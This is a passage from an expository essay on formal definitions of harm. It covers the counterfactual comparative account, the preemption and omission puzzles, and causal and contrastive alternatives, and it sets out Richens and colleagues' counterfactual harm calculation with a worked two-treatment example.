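# Formal Definitions of Harm and Whether They Can Do Without a Measure of Welfare

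## What must a definition of harm settle?

Harm is a central concept in ethics, medicine and law. Doctors learn the maxim "first, do no harm", and John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets the state coerce a person only "to prevent harm to others". In ordinary speech, a driver harms the pedestrian whose leg he breaks, and a swindler harms the pensioner whose savings he takes. *Some Acts Really Harm*, a defence of the ordinary concept, begins from examples of this kind.

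A formal definition of harm is a rule for determining, from a description of a case, whether an action harmed a person and, on some definitions, by how much. Philosophers have proposed many such rules, and critics have offered counterexamples to most of them. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes this criticism before offering its own definition. The debate over whether the concept is fit for theory has continued, for instance in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025).

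Judges and doctors have long applied rules against harm without a formal definition, because they can rely on an informal sense of what harm is. Beckers and colleagues argue that automated systems have no such sense, so somebody has to write the definition down. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, referred to harm more than 25 times, and that the European Commission noted that stakeholders wanted the word defined. The argument for a written definition is most convincing for a system that chooses by maximising an explicit score, since whatever the score leaves out has no effect on the choice. A language model trained on human writing may learn something close to the ordinary concept, but its developers still need a standard for checking how it classifies harm.

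### Harm, bad outcomes and wrongs

A bad outcome is a state that is bad for someone, however it came about. If a woman slowly loses her sight in old age, that is bad for her, though there may be no one to blame. If a careless chemist blinds her, her eyes may end up in the same condition, but someone has harmed her. Northcott (2015) holds in *Harm and Causation* that harm differs from mere badness because it is something done to a person or caused by an event.

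Old age is a cause too, and presumably every low level of well-being has some cause, so every bad state might seem to count as a harm. Northcott accepts that a bad state and a harm can be the same state, but on his view calling it a harm draws attention to how it arose, much as people call a patch of poor soil "erosion" to stress the process that made it poor. His definition of harming adds a comparison. An event harms a person when that event, rather than some contrasting event, causes the actual outcome rather than another, and the actual outcome leaves the person worse off than the other would have.

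Whether an act counts as a harm can depend on what the person's condition is compared with. Suppose someone stops a surgeon from performing an operation that would have cured a patient's blindness. The patient is no worse off than she was before, but she is worse off than she would have been with the operation. Northcott counts this as a harm and takes it as evidence against definitions that compare a person only with her own past.

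A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, such as the violation of a right, and it need not leave anyone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives clear examples from tort law, the part of private law that deals with injuries and other wrongs between individuals. A person who mistakenly walks onto someone else's land commits a trespass even if he does no damage. English law defines battery as unauthorised touching, with no mention of injury.

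People can also suffer losses without being wronged. In an example from the same entry, a defendant negligently damages the only bridge to an island, and the businesses there lose their customers. Common-law courts generally award nothing for such losses unless the businesses own the bridge. Theorists who base tort law on rights explain that the owners have suffered a loss but nobody has violated their rights. The legal economist Richard Posner instead argues that the customers will spend their money elsewhere, so the economy as a whole loses nothing even though the island's businesses do.

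Some philosophers reject this separation. Joseph Raz, whom Tahzib quotes in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, held that "causing harm" by definition means doing something that is wrong unless it can be justified. Bradley took the opposite view. One of his tests for a theory of harm, listed in Rabenberg's *Harm*, is "amorality", which requires that the theory not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. A practical reason to side with Bradley is that Mill's principle, which is meant to help decide which conduct a state may forbid, gives little help if people must know what is wrong before they can recognise a harm.

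### Welfare and utility

A claim that someone is worse off is a claim about their welfare, or how well their life goes for them. Philosophers more often call this "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity, for example, may be morally good without being good for the donor. The entry also divides theories of welfare into three standard groups.

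- **Hedonism.** Welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration.
- **Desire theories.** Welfare consists in the satisfaction of a person's desires. Some versions count only the desires that the person would have if fully informed.
- **Objective list theories.** Certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and their value does not consist merely in pleasure or satisfied desire.

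These theories can disagree about whether someone has suffered harm. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experiences they like, without their knowing that the experiences are artificial. Suppose someone secretly connects a novelist to it, and she spends the rest of her life enjoying the illusion of writing great books. If the machine gives her more pleasure than her real life would have, a hedonist must say that she is better off. A desire theorist can answer that she wanted to write the books, not just to have the experience of writing them. Someone whose list of goods includes knowledge and friendship can point out that she has lost both.

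Formal definitions of harm mostly leave this dispute open and use a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. These numbers must represent how good the outcomes are for the person affected, whereas in many areas of decision theory they represent the preferences of whoever is choosing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) state in *Counterfactual harm* that their utility function describes the preferences of the affected person, whom they call the user, and that the agent who acts may have quite different aims or not know those preferences.

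The link between preferences and welfare came largely from economics. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure, so economists began to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. A set of preferences initially gives only an ordering, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes as generated by comparing options in pairs. An ordinal utility function assigns numbers that record only this ordering. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences between the numbers are also meaningful. Fishburn (2018), in *Utility Theory and Decision Theory*, credits Hicks and Allen with introducing the two terms in 1934.

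Suppose an operation can end in full recovery, a permanent limp or death. One patient gives these outcomes the values 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so their ordinal utilities agree. One surgeon offers a procedure that always leaves a limp, and another offers one with equal chances of full recovery and death. Expected utility is the average of the values, weighted by probability. The risky procedure has an expected utility of 5 for both patients, while the safe one has 9 for the first patient and 1 for the second. By this measure, the safe procedure is better for the first patient and the risky one is better for the second, which cannot be determined from their ordinal rankings alone.

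An ordinal ranking is enough to determine whether a known outcome is worse for someone than a known alternative. A definition of harm needs cardinal utility to measure how much worse the outcome is, or to weigh a small chance of death against a certain limp.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

A definition that compares what happened with what would have happened also needs a way to work out what would have happened. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine what would happen if any variable were set to another value. Variables are exogenous if their values come from outside the model and endogenous if the equations determine their values.

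The smallest useful model has two endogenous variables. Let *T* be 1 if a patient receives treatment and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. Everything else that affects survival goes into an exogenous variable *E*. Then *Y* = *f*(*T*, *E*), where *f* gives the result for each kind of patient with and without treatment.

We can fill in the rule with an example from Richens and colleagues. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. If the chance of a cure does not depend on whether the patient would have recovered without treatment, a hundred patients divide as follows:

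| Without treatment | With treatment | Patients under treatment 1 | Patients under treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 50 | 40 |
| Dies | Survives | 30 | 40 |
| Survives | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |

Each row corresponds to one value of *E*. The model can now answer three different kinds of question.

The observed survival rates of treated and untreated patients depend on who receives the treatment. Suppose that doctors can recognise the 50 patients who would die without help, and give treatment 2 only to them. Forty of those 50 survive, as do all 50 untreated patients. Someone who saw only the hospital's records would find survival rates of 80 per cent with treatment and 100 per cent without it, and might conclude that the treatment was dangerous.

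**Intervention.** To model what would happen if everyone received the treatment, an intervention replaces whatever normally determines *T* with a fixed value, written do(*T* = 1), and leaves the equation for *Y* as it is. Of the 100 patients, 80 survive under do(*T* = 1) and 50 under do(*T* = 0). The treatment therefore raises survival by 30 percentage points, an effect that was not apparent from the hospital's records. A randomised trial estimates the same quantity, because it assigns the treatment at random.

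**Counterfactual.** Would a patient who received the treatment and died have lived without it? The calculation uses what actually happened to rule out some values of *E*, then sets *T* to 0 and works out *Y* again. If all 100 patients receive treatment 2, 20 die, and 10 of them would have survived without it. If we know only that a patient received treatment 2 and died, the probability that she would have lived without it is one half. Under treatment 1, 20 patients also die, but all of them would have died anyway, so the probability is zero. Statisticians call this figure the probability of necessity.

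The two treatments therefore produce the same survival rate, and a trial that compared each with a placebo would find the same benefit. An algorithm that maximised survival would rank them equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Survival rates alone cannot show this difference, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

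Courts ask the same kind of counterfactual question when they apply the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In the example, treatment 2 is a but-for cause of ten of the 20 deaths. The test is too narrow for some cases. When two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house, neither is a but-for cause of the loss. Some definitions of harm therefore use a wider notion, actual cause, which tests for dependence while holding some other variables at their actual values.

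### The inputs to a definition

Beckers and colleagues describe a case that combines these elements. A self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on the motorway and will hit it within eight seconds. The car could alert its driver, Bob, but he would then have ten seconds to react, which is longer than the time left before the crash. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. Had the car done nothing, both drivers would have been injured much more severely. Bob claims that the car harmed him, and that with a warning he could have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt.

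To assess Bob's claim, one needs a causal model that includes what would have happened if the car had alerted him. The eight-second limit counts against his version of those events. One also needs a default, the point of comparison against which an outcome counts as harm. Steering into the fence left Bob better off than if the car had done nothing, but worse off than if it had given him a warning that he used successfully. A default can also be a level of utility that the person should not fall below, rather than an action. Finally, one needs to rank the outcomes by how good they are for Bob, with no injury first, the injuries from the fence second and the collision last.

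Hardly anyone would dispute that ranking, but others are much harder to settle. One patient may prefer a few months at home to a year in hospital, while another with the same illness prefers the reverse. To rank these outcomes, we need to know which patient is concerned, and perhaps also whether the patient's preference determines what is good for them. Neither the causal model nor the choice of a default provides that information.

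It would therefore be convenient to define harm without ranking outcomes by how good they are for the person. The question is whether some other feature can identify harm instead, such as a change in the person's condition, a lost option, a listed injury or an ignored refusal. The law of battery gives some reason to think so, since a court can find that one person touched another without authority and never ask whether the touching left the other worse off. But battery is a wrong, and a wrong need not be a harm. More basically, Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* defends the view that to harm someone is to influence their well-being negatively. If that view is right, a definition with no reference to welfare leaves out what it was meant to define.

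## Is a person harmed whenever they would otherwise have been better off?

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account of harm, though he rejects it. The comparison is between the actual world and the most similar world in which the event does not occur, which philosophers call the closest possible world.

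The account concerns harm on balance. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save his life causes him pain, which is a harm in one respect (philosophers say *pro tanto*), but the operation benefits him overall because he would have died without it. Let *W*(actual) be the welfare in the person's whole life as it went, and *W*(without) the welfare it would have contained without the event. The harm is *W*(without) − *W*(actual), and a negative result is a benefit. If a knee injury leaves a runner with a lifetime total of 70 and she would otherwise have had 75, it harmed her by 5.

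People also ask about events that have not happened, for example whether escaping from a labour camp would benefit someone. Carlson argues that we should compare escaping with staying in the camp. If the person has never been near a camp, their comfortable life at home does not affect the answer.

### The case for the account

The counterfactual account succeeds most clearly in explaining why death can be a harm. A painless death leaves nobody to be in a bad condition, so definitions that require a bad state have trouble explaining the harm. On the counterfactual account, death harms a person by depriving them of the good years they would have had. The account also implies that death does not harm someone whose remaining life would have held only misery.

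Matthew Hanser, who defends a rival account, objects that the dead have no level of welfare, so there is nothing to compare with the lives they would have led. Northcott replies that being dead has a value of zero, which he describes as the consensus among philosophers. People who say that someone would be "better off dead" seem to rank death above a bad life. Comparing whole lives avoids the question. If a woman dies at 30 and would have lived happily to 80, her life contains less welfare than it would have if she had lived.

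The account also covers harm by deprivation. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, describes a thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying patient. The thief never touches her, and she dies of her illness, but she would have lived if he had not stolen the medicine.

The account measures harm by a difference in welfare, so it allows for degrees of harm. Hanser thinks this leaves something out, because an equal decline in welfare seems worse for a person who ends up badly off than for one who remains comfortable. Northcott answers that the example confuses money with welfare. If losing the same sum of money does more damage to a poor man than to a rich one, the poor man has lost more welfare.

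Finally, the account fits any theory of welfare. A hedonist can use it to count lost pleasures, and a desire theorist to count frustrated desires. Bradley treats this neutrality as a requirement for any good definition of harm.

### The golf clubs

Bradley, whose doubts about the whole concept appeared earlier, also devised the best-known test of the account. Batman buys golf clubs and intends to give them to Robin, which would make Robin happy. The Joker persuades him to keep them. The argument runs as follows:

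1. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs.
2. If a person would have been better off without an event, that event harmed them.
3. Therefore, by keeping the clubs, Batman harmed Robin.

Premise 1 is part of the story, and premise 2 follows from the account. Bradley finds the conclusion implausible because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. The difficulty of distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit is called the omission problem.

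Hanna first narrows the problem. The account applies to events, and a non-occurrence may not be one. The account therefore need not imply that Batman harms Robin every time he fails to help him. Even a decision not to help may be harmless. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have kept dithering or forgotten about it, and Robin would still have no Batmobile.

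Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2018), replying to Hanna in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, objects that this reasoning favours the self-absorbed. If Batman walks past a drowning Robin and never thinks of helping, he has made no decision to assess and so has done no harm. A slightly kinder Batman, who considered helping and decided not to, might count as having harmed Robin. She also objects that none of Hanna's alternatives leaves Robin better off for missing the benefit. This second objection fails because, on Hanna's account, Batman does not harm Robin as long as Robin would have been no better off without the decision. But she is right that it is often hard to know what Batman would have done instead.

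Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), holds that such comparisons depend on context. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem thinks we assume that Archie was never really going to give the hat away, so Jughead would have gone without it anyway. Hanna accepts this if Archie's motive was selfish. But if Archie kept the hat because a fashion critic mocked it and he worried that Jughead would dislike it, he may have firmly intended to give it to Jughead until then. In that case, Jughead would have received the hat if Archie hadn't changed his mind, so the account implies that Jughead was harmed.

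Hanna mainly responds by accepting the conclusion about the golf clubs. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. The Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, and the change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it also harms Robin, "but just a little bit". Hanna suggests that readers who disagree may be reacting to the Joker's bad motives. They can also keep the account and add a minimum size for harms, or deny that golf clubs make anyone's life go better.

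Setting a minimum size for harms does not help when the gift is large. If Batman changes his mind about giving Robin a fortune, the account implies that he greatly harms Robin. Hanna accepts this too, but denies that a large harm always gives the agent a strong reason to avoid it. De Villiers-Botha points out that the Joker is not essential to the case, since Batman could change his mind by himself. The verdict that he harms Robin then has little support apart from the account it was meant to defend. Klocksiem has since tried to separate the question of whether a harm exists from that of who is responsible for it. Others answer the omission problem by choosing a default on which Batman owes Robin nothing.

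### The heart attack and the cannonball

In another of Bradley's cases, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A moment later, a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he had still been alive.

1. Without the heart attack, Batman would have been no better off, because the cannonball would have killed him.
2. An event harms a person only if they would have been better off without it.
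3. Therefore the heart attack did not harm Batman.

Premise 2 is again true on this account, this time because of the account's "only if" clause. The golf clubs case suggests that the account counts some things as harms that aren't, and the heart attack case suggests that it misses real harms, which is known as the preemption problem.

Suppose the rest of Batman's life would have been worth 30, the pain of the heart attack is worth −2, and death by cannonball would have been worth −3. His welfare from that moment is −2. Without the heart attack it would have been −3, so the heart attack benefits him by 1. If neither event had occurred, his welfare would have been 30.

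Klocksiem and Hanna defend this result by arguing that the heart attack harms Batman in some respects but not on balance. Hanna starts from Bradley's earlier list, on which an event is harmful in some respect if it is bad in itself for the person, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. The heart attack brings about pain. But it does not prevent the remaining good years, since the cannonball would have done so anyway, so on this list its killing him is not one of the respects in which it is harmful. Hanna adds that an event is also harmful in some respect if it belongs to a group of events that together meet one of these conditions. He then asks whether Batman, knowing that he would die either way, should care which event killed him. Apart from the pain, it seems he should not, and Bradley concedes that this makes the defence somewhat plausible.

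De Villiers-Botha is not persuaded. The incision in the surgical example is the means of saving the patient, but the heart attack is not a means of saving Batman from anything, since he dies either way. If the heart attack had hurt more than the cannonball would have, the account would classify it as an overall harm, but only because of the extra pain. Most people think the harm was his death.

A case from Alastair Norcross is harder for the account. The basketball coach Bobby Knight, angry at a philosopher named Phil, chokes him. Knight has learned some restraint in anger management classes, but if he had not choked Phil, he would have torn him limb from limb. The account implies that the choking benefits Phil. Bradley observes that, on this account, an attacker can make his violence a benefit by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something worse.

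### Repairs for preemption

David Boonin accepts the verdict about Phil. He compares the case to one in which a parking officer takes coins from your unlocked car to feed the meter, when he would otherwise have written you a much larger ticket. Taking the coins does not seem to harm you. Johansson and Risberg reply that this depends on whether the officer could have left both you and your coins alone. If he could, taking the coins did harm you, however lenient he was. Knight, too, could have walked away, even though he would not have.

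The same point counts against Klocksiem's appeal to context. In some conversations we naturally compare a broken leg with an unbroken leg, and in others with the murder that the injury prevented. But Norcross specifies what Knight would otherwise have done, so a change of context cannot save the judgement that choking Phil harmed him.

**Several events together.** Neil Feit proposes that a group of events can harm a person even when no member of the group does. The harmful group is the smallest one such that the person would have been better off if none of its members had occurred. In the heart-attack case, this group is the heart attack and the arrival of the cannonball. With the numbers above, the two events together harm Batman by 32, although the heart attack alone benefits him by 1.

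Phil's case has no such pair, because the dismemberment never happened. Feit instead groups the choking with Knight's feelings of rage. Johansson and Risberg point out that if Knight would not have touched Phil without the rage, the smallest group is the rage alone, which leaves out the choking. Magnus Jedenheim-Edling thinks Feit's account does better than critics first suppose but still fails on Norcross's cases, and he offers a different principle of plural harm to cover them. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Plural Harm* (2023), doubt that any appeal to plural harm will solve the problem.

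Hanna keeps the original account for mere events but changes it for free acts. He compares a free act with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, and the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight intended to restrain himself, but more fundamentally he intended to hurt Phil. If he had not acted on that intention, Phil would not have been hurt, so the choking harmed Phil.

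In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman modifies the case so that Knight also believes that beating people with a baseball bat improves their character. If Knight had not set out to hurt Phil, he would have beaten him with the bat to help him, which would have been even worse for Phil than the choking. Hanna's revised account now implies that the choking did not harm Phil, although nothing about the choking has changed.

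Immerman's own proposal is that an agent harms someone if and only if the agent leaves that person worse off than if the agent had done nothing at all. By this standard, Knight harms Phil. The proposal also handles a case where the original account wrongly finds harm. A woman cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken him out for a meal, which would have pleased him more. On Immerman's proposal, her kind words did not harm him, because they left him better off than if she had done nothing.

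It is unclear what counts as doing nothing when an agent does several things at once. Suppose Knight chokes Phil with one hand while holding him back from a cliff edge with the other. If Knight had done nothing at all, Phil would have fallen to his death, so the worse-than-nothing account seems to imply that the choking was harmless. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that cases of simultaneous action are fatal to the account.

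**Which alternatives matter.** The original account compares every act with what the agent would have done otherwise. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme instead traces the trouble to this, arguing that only some comparisons bear on what matters for the person's welfare. In his example, Arya is ill and must take one of three drugs. Drug A is red and would cure her. Drug B is blue and leaves her with a life not worth living. Drug C is also blue and would leave her even worse off. Arya likes blue, so she takes B. If she hadn't taken B, she would have taken C.

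Suppose drugs A, B and C would give Arya lives worth 50, −10 and −20 respectively. The original account implies that taking B benefits her by 10, even though she could have taken A. Thieme instead divides the possible lives into those more like the best available and those more like the worst. If likeness depends only on lifetime welfare, the dividing line is halfway between the best and the worst, at 15. The lives from B and C both fall below it, so the important choice was between the red drug, A, and a blue one. Taking B harmed Arya because it was a way of taking a blue drug, which left her worse off than taking the red one would have done.

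The same method applies when Jill punches Jack, a rising film star. The punch disfigures him, and afterwards he gets only villains' roles in second-rate films. Jill could have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. If his life after the punch is more like death than like the successful career he would have had if left alone, the method groups punching with shooting, and both count as harmful attacks. But if the punch only bloodies his nose, his life is much closer to the unharmed one. The method then groups punching him with leaving him alone, and Thieme's definition appears to class the punch as a benefit. Thieme allows for similarities besides lifetime welfare, such as a shared episode of pain, but these would have to carry great weight to reverse the result.

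Thieme continues the argument in two later papers. *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025), in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that several objections depend on the assumption that we should hold fixed what else an agent would freely choose to do, and defends an account without that assumption. In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, he argues that no version of the counterfactual account deals adequately with these cases. He adds that a theory of harm must also consider grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another.

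Johansson and Risberg had examined the defences offered by Boonin, Klocksiem, Feit and Hanna and reached a more general conclusion. Immerman reports that they think the problem recurs so systematically that philosophers should abandon the account rather than add further clauses. They propose instead the view, mentioned earlier, that to harm someone is to influence their well-being negatively. Each repair so far has required another judgement about which alternative matters, though their argument does not prove that every repair must fail.

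### Harm as a guide to choice

Preemption cases concern how we classify past events, but Carlson argues that the account also gives bad guidance about what to choose. A player may throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, hitting board 2 wins $100, and missing completely wins nothing. The player can hit either board at will but cannot reliably hit the ring.

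Suppose that if a player hadn't hit board 1, she would have hit the ring, and if she hadn't hit board 2, she would have hit nothing. Hitting board 1 then leaves her $200 worse off than she would otherwise have been, and hitting board 2 leaves her $100 better off. The account therefore implies that winning $1,000 would harm her and winning $100 would benefit her, even though she has no reason to aim at board 2.

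On an alternative account, an act harms a person whenever the agent had an option that would have left that person better off. This gives the right verdict about the darts, because the player could not choose to hit the ring. But it also counts the kind words as a harm, because giving a meal was an option. And it does not apply to events that nobody chooses. Carlson imagines a machine that tosses one of two coins. With the first coin you win $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, and with the second you lose those amounts instead. If the nearest alternative to tails is heads with the same coin, comparing the two implies that winning $1,000 harms you and losing $1,000 benefits you.

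A defender can reply that harm need not guide choice in this way, and Feit has developed the most elaborate version of this reply. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that it fails. Even if it succeeded, it would leave us with a less useful definition of harm, because people mostly want one to help them decide what to avoid.

Other critics question whether the comparison has a definite result. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard theory of counterfactuals makes the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Avoiding this requires a theory that lets us ignore atypical outcomes. Adam Wingårdh's *The Real Problem with Counterfactual Accounts of Harm* (2026, *Synthese*) extends the worry to ordinary cases, arguing that in most of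 them it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that the victim would not have been.

Northcott's treatment of death suggests a partial answer. If a man had survived the accident that killed him at fifty, he would more probably have lived another ten years than have been killed by murderous aliens, so we can say that the accident probably harmed him. This is close to how people reason in practice, but it replaces the original definition with one about likelihood. A structural causal model gives a definite answer only because its equations and background conditions already determine what would have happened.

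### Causes and contrasts

The heart attack plainly caused Batman's death, even if the cannonball would otherwise have killed him. This makes the causal account attractive, since it holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes a state that is a harm for them. The version in *What it means for an event to harm* explicitly assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. If they were true, the heart attack would not count as a cause of his death, and the preemption problem would return.

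A causal account also needs a criterion for which states are harms. Northcott uses Hanser's example of two people with equally dim vision. One lost part of her sight in an accident, while a surgeon gave the other some sight after years of blindness. If dim vision is a harm in itself, the surgeon seems to have caused a harm, even though the operation improved the patient's condition. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh counts both losses of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harms, and distinguishes suffering harm from being a victim of harming. Non-comparative accounts, which treat certain states as bad regardless of any alternative, face other difficulties.

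Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argued in *Causal Accounts of Harming* (2022) that the causal account avoids several counterexamples to the counterfactual account but fails on close variants of them. The difference between harm in some respect and harm on balance helps to explain why. Knight causes Phil pain by choking him, and a surgeon causes her patient pain. To show that only Knight does harm on balance, we must weigh the pain against what each act prevented. But if we count the dismemberment that Knight would otherwise have carried out, the choking looks beneficial again.

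Northcott's contrastive account builds the comparison into the causal claim. On this account, choking Phil *rather than leaving him alone* harmed him, but choking him *rather than dismembering him* did not. The claim that choking Phil harmed him is neither true nor false until someone specifies the contrast. Thomas Bontly has also defended a causal and contrastive account.

Contrasts help explain which omissions count as harm. In one example, Northcott goes away and asks a friend to water his plants. The friend neglects them, and they die. The plants would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them, but only the friend seems to have harmed Northcott. On Northcott's view, norms make the friend's watering the natural contrast, since nobody expected the Queen to water the plants.

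Northcott does not claim to have solved preemption, but he argues that our judgements about it are too unstable to refute a theory. He compares two cases with the same structure. In the first, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do so, and most people say that the loan shark harmed him. In the second, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist, who has plenty of others, gives it to a new arrival, who falls ill from the drink. Most people say that the guest did no harm. The comparison is suggestive, but only the loan shark did something wrong, so the different reactions may reflect blame rather than instability about harm.

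A contrastive definition also makes it harder to say why harm matters. Hitting Carlson's first dartboard harms the player relative to hitting the ring but benefits her relative to missing, and it is unclear which comparison she should care about. Norcross, who holds a similar contextual view, accepts that harm therefore cannot play a fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that in many cases it is simply a fact that an act harms someone.

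### Doing without the concept

Bradley wants moral theorists to replace the concept of harm because of these failures. His list of ways in which an event can be bad for someone indicates what we could still say without it. We could say that the heart attack hurt Batman, that it shortened his life by only a moment, and that he would have had many more good years if neither it nor the cannonball had struck. It is not obvious that adding whether the heart attack harmed him would give us any further information.

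Norcross reaches a similar position from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. According to Carlson, Norcross holds that facts about harm are just facts about how the outcomes of alternative acts compare in value. A consequentialist can compare those outcomes directly. This is less helpful to a judge or doctor bound by a rule that forbids harm. They would need to replace that rule with one about pain, lost years or violated rights, and decide what to do when these conflict.

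Dropping the word "harm" would not remove the need to judge what is good for a person. De Villiers-Botha argues that the counterfactual account only appears neutral about welfare, because assumptions about welfare already shape our judgements about its test cases. Hanna lends this some support by suggesting that one way to avoid the conclusion that Robin was harmed is to adopt a theory of welfare on which golf clubs do not improve his life.

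The proposals require different amounts of information about welfare. Immerman's definition needs only an ordinal ranking, which is enough to establish that Phil would have been better off in peace. Hanna needs cardinal utility to weigh the pain an act causes against the pain and loss of goods it prevents. Thieme's question about Arya also requires cardinal utility, because we cannot tell whether drug B is closer to A or to C just from knowing that it is worse than A and better than C.

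## How is harm calculated against a default action?

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a calculation. It compares how a person fares with how they would have fared if the agent had taken a specified default action, such as giving a placebo. Philosophers usually make the comparison with the agent not acting. The calculation allows for uncertainty about how the person would have fared. People can use it after the event to establish whether an action did harm and how much, or beforehand to predict the harm an action may do and weigh it against the benefit.

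### The definition

Suppose an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. The harm to the person affected is

harm = E[ max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *Y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)} given *a*, *x*, *y* ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- *ā* is the default action.
- *x* is the context, which covers whatever matters to the outcome but does not depend on the action, such as a patient's age and medical history. It is therefore the same in the real case and the imagined one.
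- *Y*′ is the outcome that the default action would have produced.
- *U* is the utility function of the person affected. It can depend on the action as well as the outcome, so a gruelling treatment can score lower than a mild one with the same result.
- E is the expected value.

The calculation first subtracts the person's actual utility from the utility they would have had under the default action. If they would have had 10 and in fact have 7, the harm is 3. If they are better off than they would have been, the difference is negative and the "max" replaces it with zero. Usually nobody knows exactly what the default action would have led to, so the last step averages over the possibilities, using probabilities from the structural causal model. Because the formula compares whole outcomes, it measures harm on balance, as the counterfactual account does.

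The definition of benefit swaps the two utilities:

benefit = E[ max{0, *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *x*, *Y*′)} given *a*, *x*, *y* ]

It matters whether we compare outcomes before or after averaging. Suppose an operation leaves a woman with a limp, and her utilities are 10 for full recovery, 5 for a limp and 0 for death. Without the operation she would either have recovered fully or died, and her doctors think the two equally likely. Comparing first gives an even chance of a harm of 5 or a benefit of 5, so her expected harm and expected benefit are each 2.5. Averaging first compares her 5 with an average of 5 and finds neither harm nor benefit, even though the operation either prevented a full recovery or saved her life.

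To predict an action's harm, one averages the formula again, this time over the action's possible outcomes. The action can also be an event that nobody chose, such as a disease. Richens and colleagues suggest estimating the harm of multiple sclerosis by having one model generate the brain scan that a patient would have had without the disease. A second model would then convert the real and generated scans into expected years of life, adjusted for quality.

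### The two treatments in full

In the earlier example, treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the others. To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues assume that patients vary in three independent traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would survive without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust. Patients on treatment 2 die if they are allergic, whether or not they are robust.

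Let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and let the default action be no treatment.

Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. The treatment benefits patients who are neither robust nor resistant, who make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all patients.

Half of those who die under treatment 2 were robust, so for a patient who has died the formula gives a harm of 0.5. Before treatment, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The treatment benefits patients who are neither robust nor allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all patients.

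| | Survival | Gain over no treatment | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The table illustrates the paper's Theorem 1, that the gain in expected utility over the default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The gain is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. The proof uses the identity max{0, *z*} − max{0, −*z*} = *z*, which holds for any number *z*. If *z* is a person's actual utility minus their utility under the default, the two terms are that person's benefit and harm, and averaging over everyone gives the theorem.

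If a hospital knows only that a treatment raises survival by 30 percentage points, it knows how much the benefit exceeds the harm, but not how large either is.

### Harm aversion

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept one more unit of harm in return for one more unit of benefit, since by Theorem 1 the two cancel out. Many doctors would not. To represent their attitude, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility:

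*V* = *U* − λ*h*

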